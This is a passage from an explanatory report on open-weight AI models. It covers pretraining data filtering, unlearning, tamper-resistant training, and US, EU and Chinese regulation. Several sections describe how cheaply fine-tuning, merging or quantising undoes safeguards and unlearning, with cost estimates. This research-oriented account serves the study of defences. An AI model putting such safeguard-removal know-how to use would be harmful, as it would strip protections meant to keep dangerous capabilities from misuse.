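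Filtering worked, and it worked better in larger models. In the largest, it lowered the correlation for mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left other proteins almost unaffected. Between the smallest and largest size, the unfiltered model's correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196, and the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. The filtered model therefore got

0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36%

of the benefit of greater size for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins. The average hides large differences, though. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and for some others the filter made hardly any difference.

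Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. This restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case it took up to 24 × 10¹⁸ calculations. An H100 can do about 989 × 10¹² a second at its rated speed, and they assumed that it would manage 34% of that in practice:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours.

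At $4 an hour, the cost is just under $80. It rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but sequence models are usually small. Because honest virologists and would-be attackers can fill the gap equally cheaply, the exclusion does less harm to science but also offers less protection.

These tests measure predictions about viral proteins, and nobody has established how the scores relate to a model's ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

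### Filtering text before training

Filtering has lasted longer in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of specialist terms and passes those containing fewer than two, which is about 91% of them. A small language model then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training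 run, including a lot of harmless biology.

The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never presented the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

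The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed. The models resisted this attack well through 10,000 steps (each a single adjustment of the weights) and about 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50 and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap, but think the real obstacle may be getting good data. Specialists spent more than $200,000 making the papers and questions used in these tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. An attacker who wants to train a protein model on the sequences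 that were filtered out doesn't have this problem, because those sequences are free and already organized.

The models in this study are also small and weak by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what remains. Thinking Machines, which hopes to separate dangerous knowledge from general intelligence, calls this an open question. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering has a larger effect as protein models grow. Other researchers have found the same in language models, but only in those with up to 5 billion parameters.

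OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Besides filtering out hazardous text, the company roughly halved several of its wider biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which had about the same general ability and was trained without this halving. The two did about equally well on the biology tests, so the halving seems to have achieved little.

One likely reason is that facts appear in more than one place. Suppose that five documents contain some fact and that a developer drops half of all documents at random. The chance that at least one of the five survives is

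1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

A filter that targets the fact itself should do much better. The comparison is rough because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A user could paste in a paper, or connect the model to a search tool that finds one.

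This weakness may matter less than it sounds, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But finding it takes skill, and human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether a large model without the background knowledge uses a search tool less well on difficult real tasks than one that has it.

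### Facts, habits and skills

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has done worse with narrow scientific topics, as Evo 2 shows, and with habits such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. (Casper and O'Brien led both this review and the filtering study, so they are partly assessing their own work.)

Studies of toxic text have found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some experience of harmful text to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to habits such as rudeness, which require no special information, but not to precise facts. A model can give the details of a laboratory method only if it has learned them from the few documents that contain them.

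Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming. Defenders also use text about how attackers break into a system to learn how to protect it, and Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can separate offensive knowledge from defensive knowledge.

The gpt-oss study suggests another difficulty, which is that a model that improves at long computer tasks will probably improve at hacking too. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, with little effect. Most of its remaining failures had nothing to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, and developers want to correct those faults for every kind of work. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise, and filtering documents doesn't limit what a model learns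 through practice.

| Ability | What a filter would have to remove | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining dangerous biology | Specialist papers and similar text | Worked in small models and resisted long fine-tuning |
| Predicting mutations in viruses | Viral sequences | Worked, but cost under $80 to undo in protein models |
| Making sexual images | Adult pictures | Seemed to work in Stable Diffusion 2, which few people then adapted |
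| Hacking | Much ordinary programming and security text | Open question |
| Rudeness and compliance | Toxic or harmful text | Mixed, and sometimes counterproductive |

Filters also have to work across languages and kinds of data. A list of English terms will miss the same facts in Chinese, and a text filter will miss those in a diagram. A developer may discover these gaps only at the end of an expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

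### Removing knowledge after training

It would be much cheaper to train on everything and then delete the dangerous parts. Researchers call this unlearning. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, adjusts a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. If *h* stands for the old activations and *h*′ for the new ones, the training reduces

‖*h*′ − *h*‖ on harmless text, plus max(0, cos(*h*′, *h*)) on harmful text.

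The first term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. The second is meant to scramble the model's representation of harmful text. Its cosine measures how closely the old and new activations match in direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering before any tampering. It also stopped models from using information from a paper in the prompt, which filtering can't do. But it failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles. A hospital that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own records might accidentally remove the protection.

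Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. If the knowledge is only hidden, that would explain why recovery is so fast, since fine-tuning only has to undo superficial changes to the model rather than teach it the subject again.

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, and the combination resisted several attacks better than either method alone. None of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant paper in the prompt.

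They also tried teaching the models false biology by training them on versions of the papers that Claude had rewritten with errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models' test scores often went up. They suspect that even wrong papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Training against tampering

A more ambitious approach is to rehearse the attack during training. Software repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. In outline, it looks for weights *θ* that make

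*E*(*θ*) + *λ* × *D*(*A*(*θ*))

as small as possible. *E* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *A*(*θ*) is the set of weights after the simulated attack, and *D* measures how dangerous the attacked model is. The number *λ* sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for protection.

Casper and colleagues note that each method trains a model to resist only a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can use others. Inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers test them, the best last for several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was expensive and hard to run reliably.

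Training a model against disturbed activations instead of changed weights takes less compute. O'Brien and colleagues added this method to circuit breaking and found that it helped somewhat against cleverly worded prompts, but that circuit breaking performed about the same overall with or without it.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer. Six concern training data and training methods, and include most of the difficulties above. Four concern testing, and the rest cover staged release and tracing models after release. One of the testing problems is whether anyone can build enough resistance into a model to make a practical difference. Even a defence that holds for thousands of steps may fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

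Weak testing can also make a defence look better than it is. Researchers mostly test defences by fine-tuning the model, but merging it with another model, removing some of its weights or quantising it can also weaken safeguards. Many people quantise models simply to fit them on their own computers.

### Keeping the full version for fewer people

Some researchers want to make dangerous knowledge cleanly removable from a model. During training, they steer everything the model learns about a chosen subject into a small set of weights. The developer can delete those weights before publishing the model and keep the complete version for vetted users, such as virologists. Maiwald and colleagues count having both versions as an advantage over filtering, which produces only one model. But an attacker could still try to fine-tune the published version on the missing subject.

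Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) propose a form of staged release for biology in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Developers would hold back a model with a worrying ability while auditors, public-health laboratories and companies that screen DNA orders test it and update their defences. Trump and colleagues think this may take weeks or months, longer than for software, and want the developer to publish what would end the delay and what changed during it.

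Others propose controlling the data. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this, because their models needed examples from a family of viruses to perform well on it and learned little about it from other families. Cheap computing is therefore not much use to an attacker who can't get the sequences. But sequences already in public databases are as hard to recall as published weights, so controls would work best for data that laboratories have not yet released.

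## What governments require and what control remains

A government can restrict a model far more easily before the public has downloaded its weights than after. Even so, in early December 2026 developers in the United States, the European Union and China could all lawfully publish a highly capable model. The EU requires developers to document their models and, above a certain size, manage the risks. China mostly regulates the services that companies build with models. The United States leaves release largely to developers and is more concerned with which country a model comes from.

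### American policy since 2024

President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to review open-weight models. In its 2024 report, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, if necessary by compelling audits, to track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and to stay ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

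President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, was more favourable to open models. It left the decision to release a model to its developer and proposed helping start-ups and universities get computing power. It also called for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which led to the tests of DeepSeek. The Energy Department has since started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models, and Hedlin wants the government to build on it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

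The success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived talk of a ban on Chinese models, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026). Officials were also considering milder measures, such as security warnings and limits on government purchasing. The year before, the Commerce Department had looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Listing them would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which summarises an Axios report.

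That probably overstates the effect of a listing, because the Entity List mainly restricts what companies may export to a listed firm, not what Americans may download from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans could still download its GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A listing may still make American companies wary of working with the developer.

Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had listed no Chinese laboratory over distillation and had imposed no general ban. In November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, called this a "name and shame" approach and said it was unclear how much support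 it had. Airbnb, one of the companies the requirement would cover, told Reuters that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers.

### The House chairmen's report

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

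The report makes 12 recommendations. Those listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a "bill of materials" naming the AI components in a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these is a general ban on private use, and the report doesn't change the law.

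The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that runs downloaded weights on an isolated network can cut off the model's developer completely, whereas network equipment often depends on its manufacturer for updates. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to find. Someone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

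### American laws already in force

The clearest American bans apply to government use. Texas, New York and several other states barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the defence authorisation act signed that December excludes its models from Defense Department systems. These bans don't stop a private company or a hobbyist from running the same models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027.

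California's law has no exemption for open weights and doesn't require anyone to keep weights private. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and after an open release it may learn of very few.

### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The model's provider, usually its developer, must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

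A free and open-source release removes the first two duties, but the provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. So even a provider that qualifies for the full exemption must publish more about its data than many open-weight developers have chosen to.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or makes large users get separate permission. The other conditions are that the developer doesn't monetise the model and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

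Many models that the press calls open source fall outside the exemption. FLUX.2 dev does not qualify because its licence is non-commercial. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open appear not to qualify because companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement. A model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence can qualify if it meets the other conditions.

A provider loses the whole exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. They have to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A provider can argue that a model above the 10²⁵ threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a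 model below it as a systemic risk.

For an open model, much of this work has to happen before release. Testing and filtering before then can change what people download, but protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public.

### How far European enforcement has got

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it and require a provider to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the larger figure once turnover passes

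€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. However, its unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Providers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

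The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a closed model across Europe, but it could not remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded, even if it closed the official download page. A fine would still give the developer a reason to be more careful with its next model, provided the developer has money or customers in Europe.

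Europe has also begun to regulate AI by how it is used. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source systems don't cover prohibited practices, so the ban should apply to a free "nudify" app as well as a paid one. It is less clear how the ban applies to model weights released on their own, because the Act treats a model as a component of a system.

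### China's support for open models, and its limits

Chinese leaders have encouraged open release without promising to allow it indefinitely. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as an unresolved tension rather than an endorsement of every release. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI give development and security equal weight.

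Those rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there must control the chatbot's output, whether the model is open or closed. The rules don't apply to someone abroad who downloads the same weights, although some of the censorship may remain in the model.

TC260, China's national standards body for cybersecurity, has issued guidance specifically on open models. According to Tse and colleagues, it wants developers and open-source communities to work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. The guidance does not set a capability limit above which developers must keep their weights private.

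China is considering stronger measures. In July, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models and imposing harsher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same week, policy analysts warned in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that regulation might shift.

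Limiting overseas access while still publishing the weights would be very hard, because one person in China could send the file abroad. A serious export limit would in practice mean keeping the best models closed. That had not happened by early December. Moonshot AI and Z.ai had both published stronger models since the July meetings. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has now set its own conditions for future releases, including when it would restrict access to weights. This is a company policy and is weak evidence of what the government will do.

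Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must not have considered the risk unacceptable. That is reasonable, though officials may also have been slow to recognise a risk or unable to agree on one. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown on open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt one.

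### What a compute threshold measures

Regulators use training computation as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. For most language models, the total is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

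DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. R1 came close to the best closed models at reasoning, and the extra training it received is unlikely to have made up the difference.

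The formula doesn't suit image generators, but the model card for the first version of Stable Diffusion reports 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can do 312 × 10¹² operations a second at its rated speed. If the chips managed 30% of that, the total was

150,000 × 3,600 × 0.3 × 312 × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²² operations.

| Model | Approximate operations | General-purpose in the EU (10²³) | Presumed systemic risk in the EU (10²⁵) | Covered in California (10²⁶) |
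|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 5 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No, because it writes only DNA | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

(The table applies today's thresholds to older models to show where the lines fall. The deadlines in each law are a separate matter.)

Stable Diffusion falls below even the lowest compute threshold, yet offenders have used versions of it to make sexual images of real children. Depicting a person takes much less computation than finding flaws in an operating system. No threshold designed to pick out the most capable models will cover a small image generator, and one low enough to include it would also cover thousands of harmless models.

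The biological model Evo 2 doesn't count as general-purpose under the European rules because it doesn't produce language, images or video, although training it took about 20 times the minimum computation. Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been well above it, but Trump revoked the order before the Arc Institute released the model in February 2025.

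Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold over time. A model like Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would not reach 10²⁵ operations until it had learned from about

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens.

Reinforcement learning adds to that total, but distillation lets a developer acquire some of a stronger model's ability with far less computation.

### Why cheap modifications escape

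The European rules also cover people who modify a model. According to CADE, someone may become a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, using the same assumptions about an H100's speed as Maiwald and colleagues, that is about

(10²⁵ ÷ 3) ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10⁹ seconds,

or 2.75 million hours on one chip. At $4 an hour, it would cost $11 million. The House chairmen say that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars.

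The cost of modifying a model is a poor guide to how much danger the change adds. Under this rule, a company that spends millions improving a model in another language could take on a provider's duties, while a hobbyist who publishes a version that never refuses would not. The rule makes sense for ordinary users, though, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records shouldn't have to assess systemic risk.

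### What a national ban would catch

A US ban on Chinese models would be easiest to enforce against companies. American cloud providers would stop offering Kimi, and large businesses would replace it because they have auditors and could lose government contracts. The ban would do little to stop people who already have the weights or can download them from a foreign site. According to Uko's report, downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

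The government would also have to decide when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is an American product built on a Chinese model. Companies could easily avoid a ban limited to the original files by fine-tuning the model slightly. A ban on every model derived from the original would reach many products whose owners may not know they contain a Chinese model.

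Courts might strike down a broad ban on downloading. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the Constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to weights, which are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can read like code.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on Chinese models would restrict models by origin rather than danger. It would cover Alibaba's harmless transcription tools but not Stable Diffusion, which came from Britain and Germany, or any American model with the same hacking capabilities as a Chinese one. Sorting by origin makes some sense if the aim is to keep Chinese software out of power stations, but very little if it is to stop criminals from using AI.

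### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or make it harder to find in searches. These measures affect casual users most, and developers can release models without such a site. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, where people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another. No central server holds the file, so nobody can remove it for everyone.

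A model's file size affects how quickly copies spread. On a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (1.72 gigabytes) takes about two minutes to download, while Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) takes nearly 35 hours. A determined person could still download either, but an ordinary user is far less likely to keep or share a copy of Kimi K3.

The law mostly requires sites to respond to illegal content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must let people report such content and must act on valid reports. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States has required many platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Act covers images, not the tools that make them, so a victim can't use it to get a model that generates her face taken down.

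Cloud companies have more power over large models. NTIA observes that people are more likely to run large, heavily used models in commercial data centres, so governments can direct legal demands at the companies that operate them. A company that sells access to a particular model can log requests, add filters and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

A company that only rents out chips sees much less. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. This would help to find someone building a new frontier model, which takes thousands of chips for weeks. But an attacker can run Kimi K3 on about 20 chips, and a rental that small looks like ordinary business. The cloud company could inspect what runs on its machines, but customers such as hospitals rent private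 servers to avoid that kind of inspection. Cloud companies also have no control over models running on home computers.

### Companies that put a model to work

A bank that builds a customer-service agent on an open model decides what the agent may do. It can bar the agent from moving money, run it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and require an employee to approve unusual actions. These controls protect the bank even if the model is easy to hijack. Foerster and Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that much of an AI agent's danger comes from the software around the model and the access people give it.

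The company can also replace the model if someone finds a flaw, provided it knows which model it has. The need to know this is the best argument for the chairmen's bill of materials. If a supplier has renamed a Chinese model, a customer who reads a security warning about the original won't know that it applies to theirs. However, the list is accurate only if the supplier is honest, and rules for deployers don't restrain criminals who deploy the model for their own purposes.

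### Licences in court

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can be liable for infringing copyright. The same claim might fail for a model's weights. American copyright law protects what a human being creates, and training software sets the weights automatically, so a court might find that the developer owns no copyright in them.

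The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. That works best against a company that clicked "accept" on the official download page, and badly against someone who got the file from a friend without agreeing to any terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence gave companies based in the EU no right to use the model, and Meta could enforce that much more easily against a bank in Frankfurt than against a student there.

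Licences can make large companies pay, add a label or avoid a forbidden use, if the developer is willing to sue. They do almost nothing to prevent crime, because someone planning fraud has already accepted a much greater legal risk than being sued for breach of contract. NTIA also warns that usage restrictions can be hard to enforce.

Copyright law could also affect whether anyone may distribute the weights. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, because the weights don't store the pictures it learned from. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, and found that the weights contained copies. That case concerned closed models, but if higher courts followed its reasoning, publishing an open model's weights could count as distributing the works it had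 memorised.

### Who pays for harm

A new EU directive on defective products applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people whose health or property is damaged by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software.

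This puts the cost on a business that can test the model before using it, and protects a volunteer who publishes a model for free. Meta and Alibaba are less clearly protected because they give weights away as part of a commercial strategy, and courts may have to decide whether that counts as a commercial activity.

The directive covers defects, so it would be difficult to use against deliberate misuse. A victim of a fake sexual image would have to show that the model was defective even though it did what its user asked. In the United States, someone suing a developer for negligence would often have to prove that the developer could have foreseen the crime and that the user's decision didn't relieve the developer of responsibility. Published warnings and safety tests might help prove that the crime was foreseeable. That gives a cautious developer a reason to test less, unless the law requires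 testing or courts treat a lack of it as negligent.

Money also can't repair every harm. A court can order a company to compensate the victims of a bank's faulty chatbot, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. For the largest dangers, liability helps only if fear of it changes what a developer does before release.

### Police

Police can pursue the person who misuses a model, whatever its licence or size. Hacking, fraud and sharing child abuse images are crimes with or without AI. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in a 19-country operation against a group that shared AI-made images of child sexual abuse. That same month, the British government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to make such images, with up to five years in prison. Such a law could cover the small adapted models that fall below compute thresholds,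 because it depends on what the tool is designed to do. It would be harder to apply to a general image model that can also make these images.

Police first have to learn about the crime, and private use of an open model leaves few signs. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. They said he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. Instagram would have had nothing to report if he had kept the images on his own computer. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home as unconstitutional, but let the charges of making and sending them proceed. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

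Hackers are harder to catch because they may be in a country that won't arrest them. The House chairmen describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Identifying the software can help other banks recognise the next attack, but police can't identify the attacker from it because anyone can download it.
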